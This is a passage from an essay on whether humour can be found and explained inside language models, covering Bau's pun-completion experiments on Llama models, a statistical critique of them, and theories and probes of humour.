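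The pragmatic argument also applies to puns, though neither man was writing about them. A model that ends the tailor joke with "lawyer" hurts nobody, but one that hides its intentions might, and a researcher who spends a year on jokes can't spend it on deception. Olah's priorities support this argument, since the benefit he ranked first was catching problems in a model before anyone deploys it.

Bau replies with a story about Galileo. In 1609 Galileo improved the new Dutch spyglass from threefold to twentyfold magnification and showed the Venetian Senate ships hours before they were visible to the naked eye. The senators doubled his salary. He then pointed the telescope at the sky and found the moons of Jupiter.

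The Galileo story is a success chosen in hindsight, and plenty of curious people have pointed instruments at things and found little. A reader called Davi commented that Galileo wasn't idly curious, because he already hoped to settle a major dispute about the heavens. Bau agreed that some questions are more important than others and edited the essay. So a defence of studying puns has to connect them to a large question, rather than rely only on the fact that curiosity sometimes leads to discoveries. Bau's candidates are what thinking is and whether people will still understand the world once AI does much of the thinking.

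There is also a more modest defence, which is that puns are good practice. Researchers who want to detect lies will have to distinguish a lie from a mistake, a joke or a bit of fiction. Distinguishing a pun from a merely odd ending is a smaller problem of the same sort, and the answers are easier to check. This seems to be a decent reason for a course to use puns, and a weaker reason for a safety laboratory to do so. (The two camps are not far apart in any case. Bau and Nanda are both among the authors of Sharkey and colleagues' review, which lists monitoring AI for danger and extracting its knowledge among the goals of the same field.)

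### Making and testing 205 jokes

Bau could think of only five or six suitable puns, so he asked Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT for more and ended up with about a thousand. Most were bad. In one, a door salesman was the best "closer" because he knew how to "close", which gives away the punchline halfway through the sentence.

He then had models explain each joke before rating it from 0 to 10. Jokes that averaged less than 7 went back to Claude for repair. This left him with perhaps a hundred funny jokes and another hundred that were nearly funny, which he fixed by hand.

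The five Llama models then each completed every joke 21 times, with no other sentences before it, which gave 21,525 answers. When a model gave a word that was on neither list, Claude classified it as plain, funny or neither. Pun endings made up 16% of the answers from the 3B model (3 billion weights), 25% from the 8B model, 36% from each of the two 70B models and 41% from the 405B model.

These averages cover very different jokes. For 24 of the 205, every model nearly always gave the pun. One example is the arctic navigator who was great at parties because he knew how to break the "ice". Most people would finish "break the" with "ice" in any sentence, so a model can give the pun without using the information about the navigator. Another 88 jokes, like the tailor's, almost never got a pun ending. Model size made the most difference for the jokes in between. In a joke about why a crab never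 shared his toys, the two smallest models gave "greedy" and the largest gave "shellfish" every time.

Bau told his class that the first test shows only that the biggest model has read more text, and that this model may have seen some of the jokes before. He doesn't conclude from the test that bigger models have a better sense of humour.

### Two puns first

To get around this problem in the second test, Bau took 50 of the 88 jokes that models normally finish plainly and put two other sentences from the collection before each one. In one version both added sentences had their plain endings, and in the other they had their punning ones.

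In one of the punning versions, a dieter visits a paint store to get "thinner", and then two antennas fall in love on a roof and have a wedding with an excellent "reception". The unfinished sentence is about a dangerous iPhone that "was arrested and charged with ___".

After two sentences like these, a person is much more likely to think of "battery". *Experiments*, the project's notes on this test, gives only each model's most likely answer to each version. The table shows the percentage of plain and pun endings. The rest fitted neither list.

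| Model | Pun endings after plain sentences | Pun endings after puns | Plain endings after plain sentences | Plain endings after puns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0% | 2% | 80% | 76% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8% | 10% | 74% | 62% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 14% | 52% | 74% | 36% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 14% | 50% | 74% | 42% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 22% | 64% | 70% | 26% |

The effect is large for the three larger models, which usually missed these jokes without the two puns but got at least half of them with the puns. Neural Mechanics concludes that models of 70B and above have "latent pun awareness", that the 3B and 8B models are "pun-blind", and that there is a "phase transition" somewhere between 8B and 70B.

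The test is good evidence for a modest reading of "latent pun awareness", that the larger models can find many puns they don't normally produce. A stronger reading, that something in the network detects that jokes are being told and responds to that, needs more support than the test provides. Bau leans towards the stronger reading, since he told the class that the gap between the two versions is stronger evidence that the model knows what is funny.

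### How much could be chance?

Fifty jokes is not many. If a model gives a pun with probability $p$ on each of $n$ jokes, the standard error of its score is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

which for $p=0.5$ and $n=50$ is about 7 percentage points. Each joke is worth 2 points, so the rise from 8% to 10% in the 8B model is a single joke.

Chance is still a poor explanation for the larger models' results. The 405B model gave 11 puns after plain sentences and 32 after puns. The evidence against chance is weakest if none of those 11 jokes is among the 32, because then 32 jokes changed in one direction and 11 in the other. Even in that case, chance would produce a split at least this uneven only about twice in a thousand tries.

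The comparisons between models are less reliable. The project reports a 19-fold increase, from 2 points at 8B to 38 at 70B, but the increase would have been less than tenfold if the 8B model had found one more pun after the punning sentences. The difference between 38 points at 70B and 42 at 405B is two jokes, which is no evidence that the largest model is more sensitive to context.

The obvious remedy is to use more jokes. *PunGraph* (Su, Huang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a collection of 5,730 annotated puns. Someone would have to pick out those that end on the pun word and write plain endings for them, but just a thousand of these would reduce the standard error to about 1.6 points. Giving each joke several different pairs of opening sentences would also help, because in a set of 50, a few lucky pairs could change the result a lot.

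### Was there really a sudden jump?

The project tested no models between 8B and 70B, so the ability could have appeared suddenly at some size in between, such as 30B, or grown steadily across the range. Testing several sizes from one model family in that range would help settle this.

Testing more model sizes may not be enough, because the test records only a model's most likely word, and this scoring can create a jump by itself. Suppose that two puns in the context multiply the odds of "suit" over "lawyer" by ten in every model. A small model that starts with odds of 1 to 100 moves to 1 to 10 and still answers "lawyer". A larger model that starts at 1 to 5 moves to 2 to 1 and answers "suit". The puns had the same effect on the odds in both models, but the table would show no change for the small model and a complete switch for the larger one.

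It would be better to record the log-odds

$$\ell=\log\frac{p(\text{pun ending})}{p(\text{plain ending})}$$

before and after the puns. Anyone who runs the models on their own machines can calculate this for every joke, and it would show whether the 8B model is really blind to puns or just starts too far behind.

There is already a hint that it isn't completely blind. After the punning sentences, its plain endings fell by six jokes out of 50. Only one of these became a listed pun, and the other five became words on neither list. They may be failed attempts at a pun, or good puns that no list contains, or just noise. The project saved the raw answers, so somebody could simply read them. (The 8B model also gave pun endings a quarter of the time in the first test, which is quite a lot for a model that is supposed to be pun-blind.)

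### Other models' taste, and sentences that weren't neutral

Claude and Gemini wrote many of the jokes and chose the final set, and Claude labelled which unfamiliar endings counted as puns. The test therefore partly measures how well Llama's answers match Claude's judgements. This match can't easily explain the effect of context, because the same word lists applied to both versions of each joke. Relying on Claude's judgements could still change the size of the effect, for example because a fresh pun that nobody had listed would count as a miss. To reduce this problem, people could write new puns, and other people could label the answers without knowing which sentences came before them. New jokes would also address the worry that models had seen the old ones.

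A less obvious problem is that the plain sentences may not have been neutral. According to *Creating the Puns 205 Dataset*, a joke counted as normally plain if fewer than 5 of 100 random answers, 20 from each model, were puns. Even if all of those puns came from the 405B model, it gave puns in at most 4 of its 20 answers to any of these jokes, or 20%. After plain sentences, it gave puns for 22% of these jokes, when its score should have been well below 20%.

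Some of the difference might be because the first test included random answers and the second did not. But the setup of a pun may also suggest a joke even with its punchline removed. Two antennas at a wedding, for example, are odd regardless of what the guests ate. If so, the test understates the effect of context. The fix is to compare the joke alone, the joke after ordinary sentences, and the joke after puns. The first test already provides each model's most likely answer to each joke alone.

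### Awareness or imitation?

The most serious doubt is that the larger models may only have continued the pattern set by the two puns, which language models are very good at doing. If a prompt lists a few words with their opposites, a model will continue with more opposites, but nobody would say that it has a latent awareness of oppositeness. Web pages often list puns one after another, so a model trained to predict web text is likely to follow two puns with a third.

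The model can't only be imitating the earlier sentences, because it can't copy "battery" from them. It has to find a word that fits both an arrest and a phone. But it could do this by following a rule such as *end on a word that suits both topics*, without anything in the network marking the result as a joke.

Models can mistake non-puns for puns. All seven models that Zangari and Marcuzzo tested made this mistake with their altered sentences. A newer study, *I See What You Did There* (2026), tested models on puns that combine pictures and words, and found that the wording of the question also affects the results. When the prompt leaned towards puns, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 recognised more than 93% of the real ones, but it also accepted 62% of the non-puns in the set based on similar sounds and 76% in the set based on double meanings. When the prompt leaned against puns, these false positives fell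 by about 20 percentage points.

Three changes to Bau's test would help to separate awareness from imitation:

- Ruin the puns in the opening sentences, as Zangari and Marcuzzo did when they replaced "dragon" with "wyvern". If ruined puns work as well as real ones, the model is responding to how the sentences look.
- Open with jokes that contain no wordplay. If these also produce more puns, the model may be responding to joking in general. If they don't, it is probably following a narrower pattern.
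- End with a sentence that has no good pun available. A model that can tell when a pun works should finish it plainly, and one that is just following a pattern may force in something odd.

These would show which features of a joke a model responds to, but they would not prove that it finds anything funny. Knowing those features is more useful to anyone trying to write down what the model has learned.

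### A first look inside

The project's web page reports only the models' answers. It lists analysis of the models' internals as next steps: finding the layer where a double meaning first appears, looking for a feature or direction that separates puns from plain sentences, and switching that feature or direction off to see what the model can no longer do.

Bau showed his class a first attempt in the February lecture. He compared jokes with the same sentences given plain endings. He used the activations at the full stop because models often seem to store a summary of a sentence in its punctuation. The two groups were furthest apart, relative to their spread, at around layer 27, and they partly separated in a two-dimensional plot.

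A student pointed out that the sentences also end in different words, so the plot might only show the difference between "thinner" and "paint". Bau conceded that this was possible. He suspected that the punning words are nothing special by themselves, but said more work was needed to show that the separation reflected awareness of humour. Another student asked whether he had checked a small model that can't do puns. He hadn't, and agreed that someone should. If such a model separated the two groups just as well, the separation would have little to do with understanding the joke.

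The student's objection is fairly easy to test. "The painter went to the paint store to get thinner" has the same ending as the dieter's joke but isn't a joke. If the activations at the full stop still differed between the two sentences, the last word could not be the reason. The change of person might still explain the difference, so the test would need many such pairs, with many different kinds of people.

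This lecture demonstrated how to start, a week before the class on finding causes inside networks (Northeastern University, 2026). In Northeastern University's *Week 4*, students repeat the exercise with 20 to 30 puns and as many ordinary sentences, then check the result on examples they had set aside.

Researchers could also find that "pun" is the wrong concept to look for. In a lecture on 19 February, Bau (2026) said that he and a student had searched a network trained on the board game Othello for a representation of black and white pieces, but the network had encoded which pieces belonged to the player about to move.

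## How well theories of humour predict what is funny

The second of the six claims is that no existing theory of humour is good enough to supply a rule for what makes jokes funny. If one were, researchers could check whether a model follows that rule instead of having to extract a rule from the model. Theories of humour are an obvious source of concepts to test, because a model could have learned a different concept about puns from the one researchers first look for, as Bau's Othello network did with its game.

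A theory of humour has to predict how funny a joke will be, not just explain it after people have laughed. For the tailor joke, it has to predict that "suit" is a funnier ending than "lawyer" or "spoon", and ideally whether "suit" is funnier than "brief".

### Incongruity

According to incongruity theory, humour comes from a clash between what people expect and what they get. De Ponte (2026), in *Jokes Aside*, lists Kant, Schopenhauer and Kierkegaard among the theory's supporters. Later versions add a second stage, usually called resolution, in which the listener makes sense of the clash. In the tailor joke, the listener expects a lawyer but gets a garment, and then remembers that "suit" can also mean a court case.

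Incongruity alone does not make something funny, since "spoon" would clash with the setup even more than "suit" does. McGraw and Warren (2010) point out that accidentally killing a loved one is incongruous but not funny. Many jokes also contain incongruities that audiences overlook. *Humor with backgrounded incongruity* mentions talking animals, and an Italian, an American and a Russian who all share a language.

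Requiring a resolution rules out "spoon", which has no second meaning that would make sense of it. But people resolve plenty of incongruities without laughing. "The old man the boat" looks like a mistake until the reader realises that "man" is a verb and the old are the crew. Like the tailor joke, it breaks an expectation and then makes sense through a second meaning, but hardly anyone finds it funny.

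### Opposed scripts

The linguist Raskin (1985) tried to specify more exactly what has to clash. His theory uses scripts, which are bundles of knowledge about familiar situations, such as a visit to the doctor. He later summarised his main hypothesis, which is that every joke is fully or partly compatible with two opposite scripts.

In his standard example, a patient with a bad chest asks in a whisper whether the doctor is at home. The doctor's pretty young wife whispers back that he isn't, and tells the patient to come right in. Everything fits a visit to the doctor until the invitation, which fits an affair much better.

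The tailor joke has a tailoring script and a courtroom script, and "suit" belongs to both, but the scripts aren't obviously opposites. Veatch, in *Raskin's theory of verbal humor*, lists the kinds of opposition that Raskin allows, including life and death, obscene and not obscene, and good and bad. One could fit the joke to good and bad by arguing that a nice jacket is a bad reason to win a case and a strong lawsuit is a good one, but with that much freedom, almost any two situations can count as opposites.

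Oring (2019), in *Oppositions, overlaps, and ontologies*, argues that the theory's two conditions, overlap and opposition between scripts, lack adequate definitions and together are not sufficient to identify a joke. Aharoni thinks most jokes fit these conditions only when someone forces them to.

Unfunny texts with opposed scripts are also easy to find. A message from a hospital that reads "He's gone" could mean that a patient has recovered and left or that he has died. These scripts are about as opposite as any on Veatch's list.

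### Superiority and relief

Two other theories focus on the person who laughs. According to superiority theory, which De Ponte traces to Plato, Hobbes and Descartes, people laugh because they feel superior to someone else or to their own former selves. According to relief theory, laughter releases emotion or nervous energy that people have been holding back. *Do ChatGPT and Co. understand humor?* (Elson, 2025) illustrates relief theory with a colleague's remark in a meeting that his job was safe as long as ChatGPT had trouble making coffee.

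Neither superiority theory nor relief theory explains much about why the tailor joke is funny. The joke has no obvious victim for readers to feel superior to. They might feel superior to their earlier selves, who expected "lawyer", but by that reasoning people should also laugh whenever they solve a crossword clue. Relief is an unlikely explanation because a few words about a stranger's court case create little tension. People can also feel great relief without finding anything funny, as when a patient learns that a lump is harmless.

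These theories may still be right about some laughter. But Loakman, Thorne and Lin (2025) point out in *Who's Laughing Now?* that neither is easy to put into linguistic or computational terms. This is why most attempts at a formula start from incongruity or broken norms.

### Benign violations

McGraw and Warren proposed that people find something funny when they see it as a violation of how the world ought to be and, at the same time, as benign. They claim that these conditions are jointly necessary and sufficient, which is unusually bold for a theory of humour and makes the theory easier to test.

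According to McGraw, as reported in Medical Xpress' *People think immoral behavior is funny* (2010), puns break one rule of language but follow another, so the sentence still makes sense. A pun on "suit" breaks the convention that a word has one meaning at a time, but it harms no one.

McGraw and Warren gave 66 people four pairs of stories, each made up of a story with a violation and a control version without it. In one pair, a dying man tells his son to do whatever he wishes with his remains. The son snorts the ashes in the violation version and buries them in the control. On average, 44% said that the violation made them laugh, compared with 5% for the controls. In a second experiment, an assistant watched 73 people read one version of the ashes story. Of those who could see the son's behaviour as both wrong and not wrong, 44% smiled or laughed, compared with 13% of the others.

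The story that got the most laughs, in which a company hires a rabbi to promote its pork products, fits the theory less well. Of its readers, 62% laughed, but only 21% thought it was wrong and only 12% did both, so about four in five of those who laughed saw nothing immoral in it. McGraw and Warren could reasonably answer that a violation doesn't have to be a moral one, and that readers can recognise a religious rule without feeling bound by it. But this answer makes the theory harder to refute, because nearly every joke breaks some rule that somebody holds.

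Some harmless violations aren't funny. Someone who crosses an empty road at a red light breaks a rule and hurts nobody, but passers-by don't laugh.

In another of the experiments, the researchers told 39 students about a church that raffled off a large SUV to its members. The story amused 92% of those who never went to church and 62% of those who did. Both groups got the same text, so a theory based only on the text can't predict the difference.

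### Measuring surprise

Language models make one part of incongruity easy to measure, because they give every possible next word a probability $p(w)$. The surprisal of a word is

$$s(w)=-\log_2 p(w)$$

and the unit is the bit. Each halving of the probability adds one bit.

Suppose a model gives the tailor sentence a probability of 0.6 of ending in "lawyer", 0.01 of ending in "suit" and 0.0001 of ending in "spoon". The surprisals of these endings are then 0.74, 6.64 and 13.29 bits. If more surprise meant more humour, "spoon" would be the best punchline of the three.

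A related measure, entropy, is the average surprisal over all the words that could come next:

$$H=-\sum_w p(w)\log_2 p(w)$$

Entropy measures how uncertain the model is about the ending, given the setup. If "lawyer" had a probability of 0.6 and four other words had 0.1 each, the entropy would be 1.77 bits. If "lawyer" had 0.96 and the other four had 0.01 each, it would be 0.32 bits, because the setup would leave little doubt about the ending. Neither entropy, which describes the setup, nor surprisal, which describes the ending, measures whether the ending makes sense.

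Dogra, Ghosal and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement Undermines Safety*, calculated both measures for punchlines that six language models wrote for Reddit jokes. An automatic scorer trained on Reddit votes generally rated jokes higher if they contained stereotypes or toxic content. For some of the models, however, the harmful punchlines were less surprising than the others, as one might expect of stereotypes, which the audience already knows. The scorer's ratings may differ from people's, but the result counts against the idea that surprise alone makes a joke funny.

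Unlike "spoon", "suit" is connected to the tailor. One way to measure this connection is to change "tailor" to "man" and see how much more surprising each ending becomes. The table continues the invented example and adds a fourth ending.

| Ending | Probability with "tailor" | Surprisal | Probability with "man" | Surprisal | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| lawyer | 0.6 | 0.74 | 0.6 | 0.74 | 0 |
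| suit | 0.01 | 6.64 | 0.00125 | 9.64 | 3 |
| needle | 0.002 | 8.97 | 0.000125 | 12.97 | 4 |
| spoon | 0.0001 | 13.29 | 0.0001 | 13.29 | 0 |

This rules out "spoon", but "needle" now scores highest because tailors have needles. A second measure would have to check that the ending also has a meaning that fits the court case. That would rule out "needle" and keep "suit", but it would also keep "brief", so the two measures together only reproduce the two-meanings rule.

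Researchers have built working programs on this principle. Loakman and colleagues describe a 2019 program by He and colleagues. It finds a sentence containing a word such as "died", replaces that word with "dyed", and inserts a word related to dyeing near the start. "Dyed" is then surprising given the words right around it but makes sense in the sentence as a whole.

### Do the formulas predict ratings?

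De Ponte tested whether measures like these can predict how funny people find a joke. He started with jokes of the form "I like my X like I like my Y, Z", such as "I like my ice like I like my dreams, crushed". He used two models that turn a word or phrase into a vector, and compared vectors by their cosine similarity:

$$\cos(a,b)=\frac{a\cdot b}{|a|\,|b|}$$

This is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. From it he built four metrics:

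- *Obviousness* is the similarity of X ("ice") and Z ("crushed"), and should be high.
- *Compatibility* is the similarity of Y ("dreams") and Z, and should also be high.
- *Comparison* is the similarity of the two combinations ("crushed ice" and "crushed dreams"), and should be low, since a pun needs two distinct meanings.
- *Symmetry* is obviousness minus compatibility, and should be close to zero, so that both readings work equally well.

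JokeJudger, the first of De Ponte's three collections, has 521 jokes that people rated from one to five stars. His best program used the four metrics to predict each joke's average rating, rounded to a whole star. It was right 57.1% of the time, below the baseline of 61.5%.

That baseline also comes from theory. Winters and colleagues reached it in 2019 with older measures of nearly the same ideas, such as how common a word is, how many dictionary meanings it has, and how much more often it occurs in sexual writing than elsewhere. So the comparison tests two ways of measuring a theory, and doesn't show how well a program without any theory would do. The gap of 4.4 points between the two could also easily be chance, because De Ponte's percentages are consistent with a test set of 105 jokes, which gives a standard error of about 5 points.

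His other test is more damaging. He fitted a regression to predict the average ratings themselves and measured its success with

$$R^2=1-\frac{\sum_i(y_i-\hat y_i)^2}{\sum_i(y_i-\bar y)^2}$$

where $y_i$ is a joke's rating, $\hat y_i$ is the prediction and $\bar y$ is the average over all jokes. A perfect prediction gives 1, and giving every joke the average rating gives 0. De Ponte's best result was −0.02. None of the four metrics showed a clear correlation with the ratings.

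The results on the other two collections were no better. His best accuracy was 51.1% on a set of 1,895 puns and 41.8% on 263 Reddit jokes, which he sorted into five classes by votes. The largest class contains 105 of the jokes, so a program that always guessed it would be right about 40% of the time.

The one encouraging pattern De Ponte finds is that the highest-rated jokes in all three collections have a symmetry close to zero. He suggests that this may be necessary for a good joke, though not sufficient. The evidence seems weak, since only 14 of the Reddit jokes scored above 100, and if most jokes are near zero anyway, a group that small probably will be too. His own examples don't help much. A joke about leather armour being "made of hide" scored 1,486 with a symmetry of −0.16, while one about a "salted" pretzel scored only 5, even though its symmetry of −0.04 should have made it the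 better joke.

De Ponte's results are stronger evidence against his four formulas than against incongruity theory. He points out that some of the jokes have no wordplay and that others depend on stereotypes, celebrities or sex, none of which his metrics capture well. He also doubts that cosine similarity can compare meanings as directly as he assumed. But if supporters of the theory blame the formula for every failed prediction, they leave the theory with no predictions of its own.

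### Telling jokes from other writing

Theories do better at the easier task of deciding whether a text is a joke. De Marez, Winters and Rigouts Terryn (2024), in *THInC*, built a joke detector from four theories: superiority, relief, incongruity, and incongruity with resolution. They devised 155 measurements, each with a hypothesis linking it to one of the theories. To look for incongruity, for example, they gave a text to an emotion classifier piece by piece and recorded any sudden jump in anger. They counted a steady rise in optimism as a possible sign of relief.

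The complete detector had an F1 score of 0.851. RoBERTa, with no theory of humour built in, reached 0.943. About 62% of the texts were jokes, so answering "joke" every time would score about 0.76. Used separately, the four theories scored between 0.786 and 0.818, which is not much better.

THInC's advantage is that people can read what it learned. Texts with jumps in anger were more likely to be jokes, as the researchers had guessed, but the optimism measure did not behave as relief theory suggested. The three most influential measurements in the incongruity part all concerned changes in anger. These may well be useful for finding jokes on Twitter, where most of the texts came from, but they are far from Kant's idea of incongruity. De Marez and colleagues say that theories of humour are hard to falsify, and that whether one fits a joke often depends on how far the interpreter is willing to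 stretch it.

Even good joke detectors can fail on an unfamiliar kind of humour. Govindarajan and Biester (2025), in *Dark & Stormy*, collected 1,778 entries to the Bulwer-Lytton Fiction Contest, a competition to write the worst possible opening sentence to a novel. A detector trained on ordinary jokes rated these sentences about as humorous as the openings of real novels.

Govindarajan and Biester also counted surprising tokens, which they defined as those not among a small language model's 1,000 most likely guesses. The contest entries had 5.1 per sentence on average and ordinary jokes had 2.0, but the entries are nearly four times as long. About 7% of tokens in the entries are surprising, compared with 11% in the jokes, so the higher count does not support incongruity theory. In ordinary jokes, most of the surprising tokens come in the first half, with only a small peak at the end, where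 one would expect the punchline. A model has little context at the start of a text, so many ordinary words count as surprising there. The researchers do not claim that the humour lies in the surprising words.

A theory of humour can be more useful for detecting jokes than for rating them, as can a joke's layout. If all puns have two meanings, this feature helps to identify puns but can't explain why some are better than others.

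Ratings also depend on the rater. People can agree that the church raffle is meant to be funny but disagree about whether it is. Medical Xpress quotes McGraw as saying that few comedies are funny across cultures because cultures differ in what makes a violation benign. Averaging over a mixed audience hides these differences, and averages over a few people are noisy, so even a perfect theory of each listener's humour would not predict the averages exactly.

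### Teaching the theory to a model

A theory that predicts poorly as a formula might still be useful as training material. Vural, Kukul and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Learning to Think Like a Cartoon Captionist*, using captions from the *New Yorker* contest and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL models, which process both pictures and text.

In training, the models were first trained on discussions of cartoons and guides to writing captions. They were then trained on worked examples with a fixed template, which describes the scene, finds what is out of place, and works out which caption makes sense of it. In one cartoon, a giant amoeba sits in an aeroplane seat and the man beside it is complaining. The best of five captions is "I don't care if he's single-celled, he should have bought two seats." Finally, the models produced their own answers and received rewards for choosing the right caption, and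 for reasoning that mentioned the important things in the picture and followed the captionists' guidelines on style.

The largest model's accuracy at picking the more popular of two captions rose from 55.6% to 76.1%, compared with 65.6% for 21 non-experts on the same task. The models also seem to have learned something more general than patterns specific to one contest, because the smallest model, without any further training, improved from 43.2% to 74.9% on a test of identifying the idea behind a two-panel comic.

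The gains nearly vanish when the captions are closer in quality. On pairs in which one caption had ranked between 30th and 39th and the other between 300th and 309th, the largest model's accuracy rose from 50.3% to 50.9%, which is no better than chance. A professional captionist got every pair right in the easier test but only 40% here. Perhaps the votes for these captions are mostly noise, or perhaps the theory doesn't predict which of two decent jokes people will find funnier.

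The researchers also trained copies of the smallest model with some stages left out. The table shows each version's accuracy, in percent, at matching captions to cartoons and at picking the more popular caption.

| Training | Matching | Picking the popular caption |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.7 | 55.1 |
| Reading only | 41.0 | 51.7 |
| Reading and worked examples | 49.0 | 56.9 |
| Rewards only | 56.7 | 59.0 |
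| All three | 59.7 | 64.4 |

Vural and colleagues describe the worked examples as the main source of improvement. Their numbers don't really support this, since the rewards alone helped more on both tasks. The reading and the examples did add 5.5 points to the second task on top of the rewards, which is a respectable contribution. (The rewards aren't free of theory either, because one of them favours reasoning that mentions incongruities.)

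Asking the untrained model to reason step by step brought almost no improvement, so the training matters. But the worked examples also taught the model to look carefully at a picture and compare every caption with it, which might help even if incongruity theory is false. Training another copy on equally careful analyses that never mention incongruity would test this.

A person could read the template and apply it to a cartoon, but it only directs the model to look for something out of place. The model also needs knowledge that isn't in the theory, such as that amoebas are microscopic and don't normally fly, and that "single-celled" has something to do with the number of seats.

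### Recipes for jokes

Some people have turned their knowledge of humour into rules that a computer can follow. In 2013, Petrovic and Matthews did this for jokes of the form "I like my X like I like my Y, Z". Their program looked for jokes that fit four rules: people often use Z to describe both X and Y, Z is a rare word, Z has several meanings, and X and Y are dissimilar. According to De Ponte, people found 16.3% of the program's jokes funny, compared with 33% of human-written jokes of the same form.

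Pun programs such as JAPE, from the 1990s, use a dictionary of word meanings and a fixed set of patterns. Loakman and colleagues say that the patterns limit how creative these programs can be. They also describe a mistake that newer language models make. In "The sailor's pay was docked after he struggled to dock on time", the model uses the two meanings of "dock" separately, so the reader has no ambiguity to resolve and no joke to get. The mistake shows that even an obvious rule, such as that a pun's two meanings should share a single use of the word, can be useful.

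Witscript, by the comedy writer Joe Toplyn, applies classic joke structures to whatever someone has just said. Elson thinks highly of its one-liners and gives an example: a good birthday present for someone who loves knitting is a sheep. Incongruity theory accounts for this joke, because a sheep is an absurd present until one thinks of the wool. However, De Marez and colleagues list Witscript among several computational approaches that can't serve as a solid basis for a humour system, because each is vague, applies to few jokes, can't run on a computer or leaves the main task to something else. Recipes for jokes often have the last of these problems. For example, "find a present that is absurd but connected to knitting" is good advice, but it leaves the writer to think of the sheep, which takes most of the skill.

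People have a fair amount of readable knowledge about humour: recipes that work for a few kinds of joke, and a vocabulary for explaining why a joke works once somebody has found it. They can use this knowledge to rule out "spoon" and to avoid the sailor's mistake. But they don't have a rule that reliably predicts which of two competent jokes an audience will prefer. This leaves open whether a complete theory could supply one.

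This supports the second claim, with one reservation. A model that ranks jokes better than these formulas may have learned principles that no theory contains, or it may have learned the familiar principles and be much better than cosine similarity at recognising when they apply. In the second case, the theorists would have correctly identified what makes jokes funny, but not how to recognise it in a particular joke. Rankings alone can't show which explanation is right, because both kinds of model could choose the same jokes.

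## Looking for humour inside a network

Researchers who can record a model's activations can study more than the jokes it picks. The third of the six claims is that, with present tools, they can find traces of what a model knows about humour, and ways to influence it, but no rule.

A claim to have found humour inside a network can mean any of these:

- *Decoding.* Someone can tell from the activations whether a text is a joke.
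- *Use.* The network's output depends on what they decoded.
- *A rule.* Someone can say what makes the network treat one text as a joke and another as ordinary, precisely enough to predict its response to new texts.

Each of these is harder to establish than the one before. Decoding is easy because the activations have to carry the words of the sentence in some form, so a program can learn to tell "suit" from "lawyer" even if the network does nothing with the joke. To show that the network uses the information, a researcher has to change the part of the activations that carries it and see the output change. That still wouldn't explain why "suit" produced the information and "spoon" didn't, which a rule has to do.

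### Probes and directions

A probe is a small classifier that predicts a property, such as "this is a joke", from activations. A linear probe gives every number in the activation vector $x$ a weight, adds up the results and squeezes the total into a probability:

$$p(\text{joke})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot x+b)}}$$

Here $w$ is the list of weights and $b$ is a constant. Researchers run the network on texts that people have labelled and save the activations. They then adjust $w$ and $b$, without changing the network itself, until jokes score near 1 and other texts near 0. Finally, they test the probe on new texts.

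An even simpler method is to average the activations of the jokes, average those of the other texts, and subtract:

$$d=\bar x_{\text{joke}}-\bar x_{\text{other}}$$

The result is a difference-of-means direction. A new text's reading on it is $d\cdot x$, and a high reading suggests a joke.

Both methods pick up whatever separates the two groups of texts. If the jokes come from Reddit and the other texts from a newspaper, a probe may well learn to recognise Reddit posts rather than humour.

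### Why a complaint can look like a joke

Imagine a network whose activations have only two numbers. It adds $(1, 0)$ if the text is a joke and $(0.6, 0.8)$ if the tone is informal. Someone's informal complaint about a late train contains no joke, so its activation is $(0.6, 0.8)$. Its reading on the joke direction is

$$(1)(0.6)+(0)(0.8)=0.6$$

The complaint scores more than half as high as a joke in solemn prose, which scores 1. A complaint with twice as much of the tone would score 1.2, higher than the joke.

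With only two features, a carefully chosen probe can avoid the problem. Along the direction $(0.8, -0.6)$, the complaint scores 0 and the solemn joke scores 0.8. But suppose the network also adds $(0, 1)$ when the text is a question, as many jokes are. A solemn joke in the form of a question then has the activation $(1, 1)$ and scores only $0.8-0.6=0.2$. No other direction would help, because no direction in two dimensions is at right angles to both tone and question. The three features have to overlap, which is called superposition. The overlap causes little trouble as long as few of the features are present at once.

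A bad choice of texts makes the problem worse. Suppose a researcher compares informal jokes, at $(1.6, 0.8)$, with formal news reports, at $(0, 0)$. The difference of means is $(1.6, 0.8)$. On this direction the complaint scores $1.6\times0.6+0.8\times0.8=1.6$ and the solemn joke also scores 1.6, so the direction doesn't distinguish the two.

Matched pairs largely fix this. If every joke has a partner that differs only in the funny word, both have the same tone, and subtracting one from the other gives

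$$(1.6,\,0.8)-(0.6,\,0.8)=(1,\,0)$$

which is the true joke direction. The complaint would still read 0.6 on it. But within a pair, the joke reads 1.6 and its partner 0.6, so the contribution of the tone cancels and the joke alone accounts for the difference.

Pairs don't remove everything. The funny word itself still differs, as Bau's student objected, so researchers need pairs with many different words.

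### A network that knew only jokes

Researchers were looking for humour in networks well before ChatGPT. Bacciu, Gervasi and Prencipe (2016), in *LOL*, trained a small network on 10,942 English jokes, with the task of predicting the next character. They wanted to know whether it would form the concepts that incongruity and superiority theories describe. (They left out relief theory, on the grounds that machines have few inhibitions to release.)

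They ran the trained network on 2,482 of the jokes, reduced its states from 512 numbers to two, and plotted them. In the top layer, words for a stock character of old jokes, the attractive and rather dim woman, landed close together and away from "girl" and words for female relatives. The researchers took this as a sign that the network had learned material for superiority humour. They also traced the paths of individual jokes across the plot. Punchlines often made the path swing left, and a joke with three punchlines made it swing three times.

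These results show only that information can be decoded from a network's states, and most of that information isn't about humour. Words that appear in the same jokes tend to have similar words around them, so a network that predicts text should give them similar states whether or not it has any concept of ridicule. The words for nationalities fell into two clusters, and the researchers suspected that one held adjectives ending in "-sh" and the other those ending in "-an", in which case the clusters would partly reflect spelling. The three punchlines in the traced joke are all answers to questions, so the swing could mark answers rather than humour.

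This network also probably had little knowledge of humour to extract. Its creators read many hundreds of its jokes and found none particularly funny. In one, the answer to what you call a car that feels married was "A cat that is a beer!"

### The laughing head

Five years later, *Laughing Heads*, by Peyrard, Borges and colleagues, used much better material from Unfun.me, an online game in which players change a satirical headline as little as possible to make it pass for real news. For example, "BP ready to resume oil spilling" becomes "BP ready to resume oil drilling". The game had produced 23,113 such pairs.

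Simple programs that saw one headline at a time from the matched pairs were right 51% to 52% of the time, barely better than the 50% expected from guessing. The researchers then used BERT, an early language model from Google, in two ways.

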